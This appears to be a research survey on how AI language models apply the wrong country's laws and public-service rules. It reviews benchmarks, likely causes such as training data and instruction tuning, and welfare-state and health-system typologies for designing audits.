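The researchers took 100 everyday problems from posts on a Reddit legal advice forum, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They removed clues to the original location and set each problem in all three cities. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each had to answer the question, cite a specific legal provision and summarize it. They ran every prompt ten times and kept the most frequent response. Two lawyers then looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries.

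| City | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

These figures count errors in citing and summarizing the law, which is a stricter test than checking whether the advice was sound. One model correctly said that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection, which the lawyers labelled a minor error. A major error came from a question about a defendant in Sydney who flees before trial, where the model cited a section that lets offenders challenge the loss of their parole.

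Los Angeles may have done best partly because California puts much of its law into a few large codes. A model that needs a family law provision for Los Angeles can usually cite the California Family Code, whereas for London it has to choose among the Children Act, the Child Support Act and others. Across all the problems, the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London. But the number of laws cannot explain why Sydney did worse than London, because the models cited only 62 for Sydney.

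The size of the jurisdiction may explain more. Models made an error 39% of the time when they cited Australia's Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, and in all 32 cases when they cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, which applies in only one state. Curran and colleagues suggest that the training data contains less text about the laws of smaller places, though they could not check it.

The lawyers' labels show that the models' knowledge was uneven, but not that the models were replacing Australian rules with American ones. The models are from late 2024, so their error rates are now outdated.

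The more often a model repeated exactly the same response across the ten runs, the less likely that response was to contain an error, so checking for repetition may still help detect errors. This requires asking the question several times, but repetition was a better guide to errors in this study than stated confidence was in Alrajeh's.

### Matching rules to jurisdictions

Newer models do far better when they only have to choose the right rule from a list. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the law of China, California and Germany with 6,149 questions about contracts, consumer protection, crime, family and work. Each question starts from facts that could occur anywhere, such as a 16-year-old buying a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a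 legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

Some of the wrong options reverse the correct rule or state it too broadly. Others give another jurisdiction's rule, so a model can make the kind of imported assumption that would mislead the employee in Leipzig.

The questions come in three forms. The first names one jurisdiction and asks for its rule. The second asks the model to pick the option that gives the correct conclusions for all three jurisdictions. The third asks the model to match each jurisdiction to its conclusion from a pool. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the first and third forms for six of the larger models.

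| Model | One jurisdiction named | All three matched | China matched | California matched | Germany matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 30.4 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |

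When a question names one jurisdiction, most of these models score close to perfect. This is good evidence that they can recognize the right rule in three large jurisdictions, but the way Yang and colleagues chose the questions inflates the scores. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro independently agreed on the answer and the legal sources. Legal reviewers then checked the remaining questions. This filter removes faulty questions, but also many that strong models find hard.

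Weaker models did worst on German law. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.1% on Chinese law and 72.7% on German law. The small Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% on Chinese law, 89.6% on California law and 57.1% on German law. Naming her country helps the employee in Leipzig much more with some models than with others.

Yang and colleagues interpret the low matching scores as a "binding gap", in which models recognize plausible legal conclusions but attach them to the wrong jurisdiction. Llama's results fit that description, since it often got one or two of the three right. The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit it less well. A model that only confused Germany with California would still get China right, but when these two models failed, they usually missed all three, since their scores for each jurisdiction are barely higher than their scores for all three together.

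It is also odd that these two models failed more than half of the matching questions, which their immediate predecessors had helped approve. A problem with answer formatting, or with how the two models read the task, could explain both patterns. Until someone inspects the failed answers, the 40% scores are weak evidence that leading models confuse legal systems.

Models are still weak at citing legal sources, even with one jurisdiction named. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max scored 46 to 61 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and unnecessary sources. Citation is the part of the test closest to *Place Matters*, so the near-perfect multiple-choice scores do not show that models have solved that older task.

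Yang and colleagues do not report which wrong options the models chose, so the scores cannot show whether Californian rules were displacing German ones.

### Open questions about British public services

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests models on open questions about subjects such as benefits and taxes, which usually need an answer with several facts. Its dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question and answer pairs based on the British government's website, gov.uk. Because the instructions specify that the model is advising UK citizens, the test measures how well models answer questions about Britain, not whether they would have assumed Britain without being told.

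A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote both the questions and the reference answers from the text of gov.uk pages. A smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, then did the scoring. It split each reference answer into separate facts and each tested model's answer into separate claims, and decided whether the reference supported each claim. If the reference contains $K$ facts and the tested model makes $M$ claims, of which $S$ have support, the score combines two quantities:

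$$P = \frac{S}{M}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ falls when the answer contains unsupported claims, and $R$ falls when the answer has fewer supported claims than the reference has facts. The final score $F$ is high only if both are high.

If the reference contains 10 facts and the model makes 27 claims, of which the judge accepts 21, then $P$ is 21/27, or 0.78, $R$ is 1, and the score is 0.875. Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this on average, scoring 0.87 and making about 17 more claims per answer than there were facts in the reference.

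The example also shows a weakness in the scoring, because 21 claims cannot each match a different fact when there are only 10 facts. Some claims may repeat or subdivide the same fact, and Majithia and colleagues describe the longest answers as repetitive. But the judge could also have given this score by accepting claims the reference doesn't support. The researchers checked 100 scoring outputs by hand and found only minor differences between the judge and people. This is reassuring, but 100 is a small sample for a set this large.

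Without examples in the prompt, the eleven models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87, but individual scores varied widely. GPT-5.2, for example, had a median score of 0.96, a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Most of its answers matched the reference closely, but a minority scored very low, and the person asking can't tell which kind they received.

The models almost never declined to answer. Kimi K2 declined most often, at 1.4%, and GPT-5.2 declined 0.2% of the time. Majithia and colleagues argue that models need to state their limits more often when people ask about public services.

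The ranking of the models is less reliable than the variation within each one. Llama 3.1 8B, which also served as the judge, averaged 0.84 and finished ahead of the much newer GPT-5.2. The researchers warn that Llama may have favoured its own answers. They also tested GPT-5.2 on only 500 questions, compared with 7,355 for most other models.

Some reference answers are doubtful. In one published example, an invented employer under 18 asks for help paying an employee's tax refund. According to the reference answer, payment typically takes three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days". A model that gave the correct waiting time could lose points for disagreeing with this answer.

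The score does not separate American rules from other unsupported claims. But the questions have a region of the United Kingdom attached, so a future analysis could check whether models give English rules to people in Scotland or Northern Ireland.

### Poor countries and local services

Britain, California and Germany are among the best-documented places in the world. In *RADAR*, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) covered 166 countries, including many that other tests leave out. They told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek that the user was a citizen and resident of a particular country, then asked in English about twenty public services, with questions such as "How do I renew my ID?" They named only the country, except for American users, whom they also placed in Texas.

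Two of the models scored the conversations out of 10. They gave up to three points each for how specific, detailed and verifiable the guidance was, and one point for being open about uncertainty. Guidance counted as verifiable if an official source supported it. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true, because finding the correct rules for twenty services in 166 countries would have taken too much work. A correct answer without a source could therefore score lower than a false one with a convincing link.

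The models gave specific, detailed answers for almost every country. Scores for specificity, detail and openness about uncertainty differed by 0.4 points or less between high-income and low-income countries. The average verifiability score, however, was 2.04 out of 3 for high-income countries and 1.04 for low-income ones. Jordan and colleagues found that the models tended to give a wrong or dead official link for countries with little government information online.

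The result is troubling because a person in a poor country may get an answer that looks as complete as one for Norway but is much harder to check. The result does not show whether the details were right, invented or borrowed from another country. Jordan and colleagues propose checking a sample by hand and counting confusion between jurisdictions as one of the errors.

The gap between rich and poor countries was widest for health care. Answers about high-income countries scored 2.90 points higher on booking an appointment with a general practitioner (GP) and 2.78 points higher on getting a diagnostic test, compared with 1.18 points higher on filing income taxes. The researchers suggest the tax gap is smaller because tax procedures are more standardized and better documented, while many separate providers handle primary care.

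The question may also contribute to the gap by carrying an imported assumption of its own. Asking how to book a GP appointment assumes that patients book appointments with a general practitioner. In a country where people usually walk into a clinic and wait, there may be no official booking page to cite, so even a perfect answer could lose points for verifiability.

Models also scored poorly across countries on questions about services that local offices run, such as marriage certificates and ID renewal. This is consistent with the poor results for New South Wales tenancy law. Models seem to have learned less about the rules of a single state or town than about national rules, and a question that names only the country doesn't specify which local rules apply.

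The scores are more reliable for countries than for individual answers. The two judges ranked the countries almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, but agreed only moderately on individual answers.

### What general knowledge tests reward

A high score on a general knowledge test is a poor guide to how well a model knows institutions outside the West. One of the best-known tests, MMLU, contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and developers often translate it to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

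Most of that knowledge was Western. Among the questions that depended on a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Among those that depended on Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States. Translating a question about voting behaviour in the United States into Swahili does not make it a test of whether a model knows how elections work in Kenya.

The choice of questions also affects which models appear best. When Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models, the order shifted about twice as much on questions that required cultural or regional knowledge as on the rest. They recommend reporting results for the two groups of questions separately.

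## Why do models lean towards some countries' institutions?

Missing knowledge can explain some answers that apply the wrong country's rules, but not the many cases in which a model gives the right rule once the user names the country. Other likely causes are the mix of training text, instruction tuning, the language of the question, and the product that passes the question to the model. Researchers have tested several of these directly, but mostly on small models, and often on names, spelling or news rather than institutions.

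### What the training text contains

English dominates the training data that developers have documented. It makes up about 93% of the data for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, according to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026). Open collections are also mostly English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that the FineWeb collection has over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, while its companion for all other languages has over 3 trillion words.

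The American share of the English text is harder to measure. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sampled 175,000 addresses from C4, a widely used set of web pages, and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%. But this method counts a Nigerian newspaper that rents a server in Virginia as American. Web addresses often don't identify a country either. In a 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, whose web archive supplies much of this text, 55% of addresses had generic endings such as .com. *AboutMe* (2024) instead looked for place names in websites' descriptions of themselves. It could assign a country to 63% of the English-language sites, and most of those were American or British.

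Spelling and vocabulary give another estimate. Nayeem and Rafiei compared how often 1,813 pairs of American and British forms appear in six training collections. The American form accounted for 73% to 87% of occurrences when the pair differed in spelling, and 61% to 75% when it differed in vocabulary. These figures probably overstate the share of text about American institutions, since a Korean or German author may use American spelling to describe Korean or German law.

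Wang and Suresh suggest how such text could produce an American default. If "income tax" mostly appears near the names of US agencies, a model learns that those names are likely to come next. A setting called temperature, $T$, can then turn a modest majority in the text into a near-certain answer. The software raises the probability of each possible next word to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so a low temperature makes the most likely word even more likely.

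Suppose that after "You file your income tax return with", a model gives the American IRS a probability of 0.50 and its British counterpart, HMRC, 0.40. At a temperature of 0.1, which Wang and Suresh used, the ratio between them becomes

$$\left(\frac{0.50}{0.40}\right)^{10} \approx 9.3$$

The model would now name the IRS about nine times as often as HMRC, although the original probabilities were close. The numbers are invented, but they show that a model can give American answers 90% of the time even if less than 90% of its training text is American.

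There is some direct evidence that a term's frequency in the training text matters. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) compared what models wrote about 110 cultures with the text they were trained on. The models tended to use common terms that belong to no particular culture, even over local terms they had memorized.

### Making models forget British government pages

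Counting the pages a model could have learned from doesn't show how much it relies on them. In *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, Majithia and Simperl (2024) investigated this reliance at the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit. They made five small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families forget 20 government web pages, nearly all about welfare benefits such as Universal Credit and Child Benefit.

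The researchers reversed the usual training process on the government pages, so that the model became less likely to produce their text. They tried to keep its predictions steady on a Wikipedia article about English constitutional law. Before and after this training, they asked each model 18 questions about British welfare and one control question about welfare in the United States. One researcher graded all 190 answers by hand.

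Factual errors rose by 42.6% on average, while the models' fluency hardly changed. The American question was among the least affected, which suggests that the models had not simply lost knowledge of welfare in general. However, a single question is a weak control.

The damage varied widely. Answers about mental health support for veterans barely suffered, but answers about how Universal Credit interacts with Child Benefit became much worse. The damage tended to be greater when fewer of the first ten non-government Google results could answer the question. A model's ability to answer questions about an obscure rule may therefore depend on a handful of official pages, which would help explain why models do so poorly on the laws of small jurisdictions.

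The 42.6% does not isolate the government pages' contribution, because reverse training on a page about Child Benefit could also weaken facts that the model had learned from a charity's website.

The experiment also doesn't show that models fill gaps with American rules. In one published example, a model that had forgotten the pages wrongly told a single parent in England that other income-based benefits, such as Jobseeker's Allowance, could affect Child Benefit. This mistake involved British benefits, not American rules. The results show that thin coverage causes errors, but not which country's rules those errors resemble, because the grading scheme had no category for rules from another country.

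### What instruction tuning changes

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of about a dozen open models on the LocQA questions. They put three solved examples, such as simple sums, before each question so that the base models would answer in the right format. In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US-bias score than the base version. Tuning also tended to reduce the imbalance among countries that share a language.

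Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that tuning both raises US bias and reduces regional imbalance because it encourages helpful, inclusive replies, which leads models to list more answers. Longer lists have room for smaller countries, but the models also keep adding the United States. Across the models, the increase in the number of answers correlates at 0.95 with the rise in US bias, but only at 0.47 (p = 0.146) with the fall in regional imbalance. With so few models, the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance.

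The 0.95 is less convincing than it looks, because longer lists raise the US-bias score even when a model favours no country. If a model picks at random from the rules of ten countries, all different and one of them American, it will include the American rule in 10% of replies that give one answer and 30% of replies that give three.

The overlap is even greater in the four languages for which LocQA covers only one country. In those languages, the judge appears to have looked only for the local and American answers, so any reply with two recognized answers had to include the American one. Several of the models are also different sizes from the same family, so the correlation is based on fewer independent cases than there are models.

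The evidence that tuned models score higher than base models is stronger than the evidence that lists cause the difference. Asking the tuned models for exactly one answer would test this explanation. If it is right, their scores should move closer to those of the base models. Wang and Suresh's results suggest that this might happen in Chinese but not in English, where requiring a single answer made American answers much more common. Lists may therefore add American answers in other languages while hiding an American default in English.

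Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also found that the concentration on a few countries appears mainly after the first stage of training. They compared eight base models with their tuned versions in English, using entropy, which equals 1 when a model mentions countries equally often and falls when a few dominate. Entropy fell in seven of the eight after tuning, as the models concentrated on the United States and Japan. In Mistral 7B, it dropped from 0.81 to 0.63, even though the tuned version named more countries. Lists can't fully explain their result, since their prompt told the model to pick a place.

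The developers of the OLMo models also publish a version from partway through tuning, so we can see when the shift happens. In OLMo 2 7B, entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after training on example requests and replies, then stayed about the same (0.64) through the remaining steps. But base models completed a sentence while tuned models answered a question, so the prompt wording may account for part of the difference.

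If example replies cause the lean, it matters who writes them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which over 13,000 volunteers contributed in 35 languages, but half of the material was in English. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms outnumbered British ones in all 21 public tuning datasets they examined and made up 76% of occurrences overall. This is consistent with tuning causing an American tilt, but neither comparison of base and tuned models varied the tuning data. A direct test would tune two copies of the same base model, one on examples written by Americans and the other on examples written by, say, Indians.

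### Language as a clue to place

A model can learn to treat language as a sign of country just by predicting text. If most Chinese pages about pensions concern mainland China, while English pages concern dozens of countries, Chinese is a stronger clue to the country than English is. Wang and Suresh offer this as one reason why models so reliably answer about China when asked in Chinese.

Their results only partly support it. They told models to give a single answer. Among the replies that settled on one country, American-made models chose China 98.6% of the time in Chinese but the United States only 75.9% of the time in English. For Chinese-made models, the two rates were nearly equal, at 87.4% and 89.6%.

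Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested 24 languages and found that models mentioned more countries when answering in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84). More text may weaken the link between a language and any one country, but languages with more text also tend to have speakers in more countries.

The influence of language on models' political values varies too. In *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), five of six models leaned towards American values in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

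Comparing British and American English is a cleaner test than translation, which also changes a question's wording. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked GPT-4o for British English, the share of its replies that looked American fell from 79% to 45% on one set of questions. An auditor could ask about "labour" instead of "labor" and check whether the model mentions British tribunals instead of American agencies.

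### Knowledge that the model does not use

The strongest evidence that models fail to use local knowledge comes from an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, who changed a model's answers without giving it any new facts. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open model whose internal calculations researchers can read and alter. Gemma processes text in a series of layers, each passing long lists of numbers to the next.

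The researchers used questions such as which name is common "here", with the options "(1) George" and "(2) Sergey". In English, the model would answer "1". They also ran a Russian translation with the options labelled A and B, then copied the model's activations for the last token of the Russian question into the same layer of the English run.

When researchers copied the model's internal numbers from the Russian run into the English one at an early layer, the rest of the English question mostly overrode them. When they did so at a late layer, the model tended to give the Russian run's answer, "B". But copying them between about layers 23 and 30 made the model much more likely to answer "2", which is Sergey under the English numbering. In these layers, the internal numbers seem to carry information about place separately from the final answer. Stating the country had the same effect at the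 same layers, but stronger.

The researchers next tried to produce this effect without naming a country. They measured how the model's internal numbers changed when a prompt included a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and averaged the differences into a list of numbers called a steering vector, $v$. They then added it while the model answered questions that named no country:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

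$h$ stands for the model's activations at one layer before the push, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and $\tilde{h}$ is the result. The table shows the percentage of answers that fit each country. Every question had two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Country | Language only | Steered with the country's own vector | Steered with a vector from the other countries | Country stated |
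|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 77.7 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 91.3 |
| United States | 59.9 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 89.5 |

Steering with a country's own vector closed from a quarter (France) to a little over three fifths (Russia) of the gap. The model therefore contained local knowledge that it wasn't using, but steering was a weaker cue than stating the country.

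A vector built without any Turkish examples also improved the answers for Turkey. The vector might have encoded only "not American", since one of the two options was always American. But the improvement was similar when the options came from several countries, which makes that explanation less likely.

Surprisingly, when asked in English with no country named, the model chose the American option only 60% of the time, so English alone did not reliably signal the United States. The test covered one small model and asked about names, cities and customs. The model may handle questions about institutions such as labour courts differently.

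A model may learn both the German and the American rule without learning where each applies, partly because developers often strip web addresses from training pages. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on English-language news. One version was trained on plain articles, and the other on the same articles with the web address, country and continent at the top.

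They then asked 1,700 questions, such as which agency releases census figures, each for two countries with different answers. A model succeeded on a pair if its preference moved towards the right answer for both countries. Both versions received the country during the test:

| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion adjustable numbers | 6.04% | 7.78% |
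| 3 billion adjustable numbers | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Labels helped a little, but using a larger model helped far more, and even the best version failed on three quarters of the pairs. Models that had seen no news from a continent were worse at predicting its articles, with or without labels.

### The product around the model

A chatbot can also supply information about the user that the question leaves out. According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT may use an approximate location, based on the user's IP address, to find local results when it searches the web. It may also add saved details about the user to the search query. Sharing the device's own location is optional and off by default.

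DuckDuckGo sends the models behind its Duck.ai chatbot the date and the user's time zone and preferred units of measurement, but it sends the user's city only with permission. The time zone of the employee in Leipzig would make it unlikely that they were in Ohio, but they could still be in France or Italy.

Audits that send a model questions without any context may therefore overstate how often app users get answers about the wrong country. But a user's location can mislead the model. For example, someone in Leipzig who asks about a pension earned in Ohio needs the American rules.

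Hidden instructions could also make a model default to one country's institutions. But Wang and Suresh ran three of their seven models, one Llama and two Qwen, on their own machines, where no company could add such instructions. All three showed the same effect of language as the other four, so the effect doesn't require hidden instructions.

### What an outside audit can separate

Each cause calls for a different comparison, and outsiders can make only some of them.

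| Comparison | What it helps separate | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| The same question with and without the country | Missing knowledge from unused knowledge | Anyone |
| The same question in the app and through the developer interface | The app's additions from the model's own behaviour, if both use the same model | Anyone, but only roughly |
| Base and tuned versions of a model | The first stage of training from tuning | Anyone, if the developer publishes both |
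| The same model trained on different text | The effect of particular sources | Developers, or researchers using small models |

Outsiders can show that a closed model such as GPT-5.4 defaults to US institutions and that naming Germany in the question corrects the answer, but they cannot determine whether the default comes from the web text it was trained on or from later tuning.

Chinese-made models help separate the effect of the developer's country from that of the question's language. In Wang and Suresh's audit, these models rarely assumed China when replying in English, though they should have done so often if developers passed on their own country's institutions. Across all three conditions, answers based on China made up 6.7% of DeepSeek-Chat's English replies, 3.3% of Qwen3.5 9B's and none of Qwen3 8B's. When the models had to give a single answer in English, the Chinese-made ones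 chose the United States slightly more often than the American-made ones did.

This makes it unlikely that American staff and annotators are the whole explanation. It fits the view that developers everywhere train their models on much the same English web text, but developers can also share tuning data and other components. For example, Nayeem and Rafiei found that StableLM 2, from a British developer, splits the words they tested into the same pieces as GPT-4.

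The developer may still have some influence, since the Chinese-made models assumed the United States less often than the American-made ones without an added prompt. With only three models in one group and four in the other, that difference could be due to chance.

Developers can also try to remove American influence. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that the developer of DeepSeek-V2 filtered out training data reflecting specifically American views, and that the model then did worse on tests of alignment with the United States. But the filter targeted views, so it presumably would not have removed a page explaining how to file a tax return with the IRS.

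## How can answers about benefits and health systems be tested?

Benefits and health care suit this kind of test because rich countries handle the same problems in visibly different ways. People who lose their jobs in Copenhagen, Leipzig, Sydney and Ohio can all apply for support, but the body they apply to, the eligibility rules and how long payments last all differ. A careful reader can catch a model applying one place's rules to another if someone has written down beforehand what to look for.

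### Why sort countries into types?

Some wrong answers about benefits contain outdated facts, while others describe another country's system. An answer that puts a Danish worker's benefit rate a few hundred kroner too low probably reflects an old figure, but one that says the money comes from a tax on her former employer describes the American system. An auditor could check answers against a list of facts about each country, such as benefit rates, waiting periods and agency names, but the list would soon have thousands of entries and would treat both kinds of mistake alike.

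A typology separates these two mistakes by stating in advance which contrasts matter. It also lets an auditor who can't test every country test one or two of each type instead. And it predicts what an imported assumption will look like. If a country pays for health care out of general taxation, an answer about premiums, deductibles (what a patient pays before the insurer pays anything) and networks of approved doctors probably describes another country's system.

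The shortcut risks what Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, called "conceptual stretching", which means loosening a concept so that it covers more cases. The concept then describes each country less precisely, and researchers end up with what he called "pseudo-equivalences".

"Health insurance" means different things in different countries. In the United States it usually means a plan from an insurance company, with a premium and a list of approved doctors. In Germany it usually means compulsory membership of a sickness fund, with contributions that depend on wages. Canadians use the same words for tax-funded provincial plans. An auditor who asks a model whether each country has "health insurance" will get a yes every time, which doesn't show whether the model knows how the systems differ.

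Sartori also argued that researchers have to settle what a thing is before they ask how much of it there is, which is good advice for anyone writing test questions. "How long does unemployment insurance last in Australia?" is a question about amount, but Australia has no unemployment insurance. An auditor can usefully ask it on purpose to see whether the model objects, but an auditor who hasn't noticed the problem has built an imported assumption into the test.

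### Three welfare regimes

In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism*, Esping-Andersen (1990) sorted 18 rich democracies into three groups. In "liberal" welfare states, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, benefits are modest and go mainly to people on low incomes, while the state encourages everybody else to rely on the market. In "conservative" ones, such as Germany, Austria, France and Italy, social insurance preserves differences in occupation and status, and the state provides care only when the family can no longer cope. The "social democratic" countries of Scandinavia put manual workers and the middle class into the same schemes, pay enough to satisfy both, and take on much of the care of children and old people.

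His main measure is "de-commodification", or how far people can keep up a normal standard of living without selling their labour. He scored each country's pensions, sickness benefits and unemployment benefits. For unemployment, the calculation amounts to

$$D = c\,(2r + q + w + d)$$

The letter $r$ stands for the share of a normal wage that the benefit replaces, $q$ for how short a work record the claimant needs, $w$ for how soon payment starts, and $d$ for how long it lasts. Each gets 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on how the country compares with the average of the 18 countries. The total is then multiplied by $c$, the share of the labour force that the scheme covers. Means-tested schemes, which pay only people with little income or property, get no points for the work record, and their total is multiplied by 0.5 instead of $c$.

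Very different schemes can therefore have similar scores. A generous scheme with 13 points that covers half the labour force scores 6.5, while a less generous one with 7 points that covers 95% scores 6.65.

The real scores for 1980 have the same weakness:

| Country | Pensions | Sickness | Unemployment | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15.0 | 15.0 | 8.1 | 38.1 |
| Germany | 8.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 27.7 |
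| United States | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| Australia | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 13.0 |

(The three American scores add up to 14.2, but the book prints 13.8.)

The combined scores separate the regimes clearly. The unemployment scores barely separate them, except for Australia's, and Sweden's 7.1 is slightly below the American figure. A question about whether unemployment benefits are generous would therefore be a poor test.

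The grounds on which people qualify for benefits make a better test. Esping-Andersen distinguishes benefits that depend on need, on a record of work and contributions, and on citizenship or long residence, and he stresses that every country mixes them. In Denmark, for example, unemployment insurance is voluntary and workers have to join a fund, although the country belongs to the social democratic group, where one might expect every resident to get the same benefit as of right. A model could get Denmark wrong by copying the United States or by reasoning from the textbook image of a Nordic country. An auditor who used the country's group as the answer key would make the second mistake too.

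### What the critics mean for the choice of countries

Few typologies have attracted as many objections as this one, and most of them bear on which countries and people a test should include.

Several critics argue that southern Europe needs its own welfare-state type. *Austerity, Gender, and Multidimensional Deprivation Among Older Europeans* (2026) describes a Southern model in Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal, where income support is fragmented and people rely heavily on family when public care is limited. Germany therefore can't represent all of continental Europe. A test should include at least one southern country and ask about something families often do there, such as caring for a parent who can no longer live alone. A model applying another country's assumptions might give an American answer (spending down savings until a programme for the poor takes over) or a Scandinavian one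 (asking the municipality to send a carer).

Japan is the only Asian country among the 18 in the original scheme. It is in the middle group with Germany and France, mostly because of its scores. An auditor drawing conclusions about East Asia should add South Korea or Taiwan rather than infer their results from Japan's.

The feminist criticism affects which questions a test should ask more than which countries it should cover. *Cash Versus Services* (Bambra, 2005) reviews work arguing that de-commodification overlooks unpaid care and the women who do most of it. The index measures how a standard production worker on average wages would fare, so it is hard to apply to someone with no wage to replace. A test should therefore also ask about a mother who has been out of paid work for six years, or a man who left his job to look after his wife. The rules for these people often differ more between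 countries than the rules for a full-time worker, and a model that has learned only the standard case may fill in the rest from the country most common in its training data.

The most serious gap is that the original 18 countries include none of the low-income countries where Jordan and colleagues found answers hardest to verify. Newer typologies try to include poorer countries. *The four global worlds of welfare capitalism*, by Yörük, Oker and Tafoya, covers developed and developing countries together and sorts them into institutional, neoliberal, populist and residual types. In some countries an employee who loses a job has no unemployment benefit to claim, so a useful answer would cover severance pay or a public works scheme. A model that refers this person to a nonexistent unemployment office makes the kind of error the test is meant to detect, but a test that covered only rich countries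 would never reveal it.

Researchers who build typologies don't agree on the types either. Powell, Yörük and Bargu, in *Thirty years of the 'Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism'*, reviewed earlier reviews and found great variety in the concepts, the methods, the number of types and the countries in each. Countries' scores also change over time. When Bambra recalculated the index with data from the late 1990s, Britain's score had fallen from 23.4 in 1980 to 15.4, and Canada's had risen from 22.0 to 27.9. She had to measure a few items differently, so not all of that is real change, but a 1980 classification is clearly no guide to people's rights today.

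The typology is still useful for a test because it suggests where to find countries that differ on a stated feature. An auditor can look up that feature in current law without settling how many welfare regimes there are.

### Health care needs a typology of its own

Britain shows why one typology can't cover both cash benefits and health care. Bambra built a second index, for health care, from private spending, the share of hospital beds in private hands, and the share of the population with public coverage. Of the 18 countries, Britain had the fourth-lowest score for cash benefits but tied with Norway for the highest in health care. An auditor who expected a "liberal" welfare state to have American-style medicine would therefore be wrong about Britain.

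In the 1980s the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, distinguished three kinds of health system. In a national health service, taxes pay for care and the state owns the hospitals. In social insurance, contributions pay for care, and providers may be public or private. In the private model, people depend on private insurance. South Korea and Taiwan fitted none of these well, because each covers everyone through a single state-run insurance scheme while private doctors and hospitals provide most of the care. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a fourth type in 2008, national health insurance.

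Böhm, Schmid and colleagues (2013), in *Five types of OECD healthcare systems*, replaced these labels with three questions: who regulates the system, who pays, and who provides the care? Each answer can be the state, private actors, or "societal" bodies such as sickness funds and doctors' associations. That gives 27 possible combinations. They argue that regulation limits how a country can pay for care, and that payment in turn limits who provides it, which leaves ten plausible combinations. Of the 30 countries they classified, 29 fall into just five:

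| Type | Regulates | Pays | Provides | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Health Service | State | State | State | United Kingdom, Sweden, Spain |
| National Health Insurance | State | State | Private | Canada, Australia, Italy |
| Social Health Insurance | Societal | Societal | Private | Germany, Austria, Switzerland |
| Etatist Social Health Insurance | State | Societal | Private | France, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |
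| Private Health System | Private | Private | Private | United States |

The exception is Slovenia, where societal bodies regulate and pay but the state provides most of the care.

This finer scheme is more useful to an auditor because it shows which details suggest an American source. Most Canadian doctors work in private practice, as American doctors do, so an answer that mentions this is correct and isn't evidence of American assumptions, but an answer that tells a Canadian to have a private insurer pay for a hospital operation is. An auditor who knew only that Canada has a "public system" might mark both answers wrong.

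The labels still need care because researchers apply them differently. Lee and colleagues use "national health insurance" for South Korea and Taiwan, but Böhm and colleagues use it for Canada and Italy and put South Korea in another category. This is a small example of the problem Sartori complained about, and a good reason to describe the three features in the test and leave out the labels.

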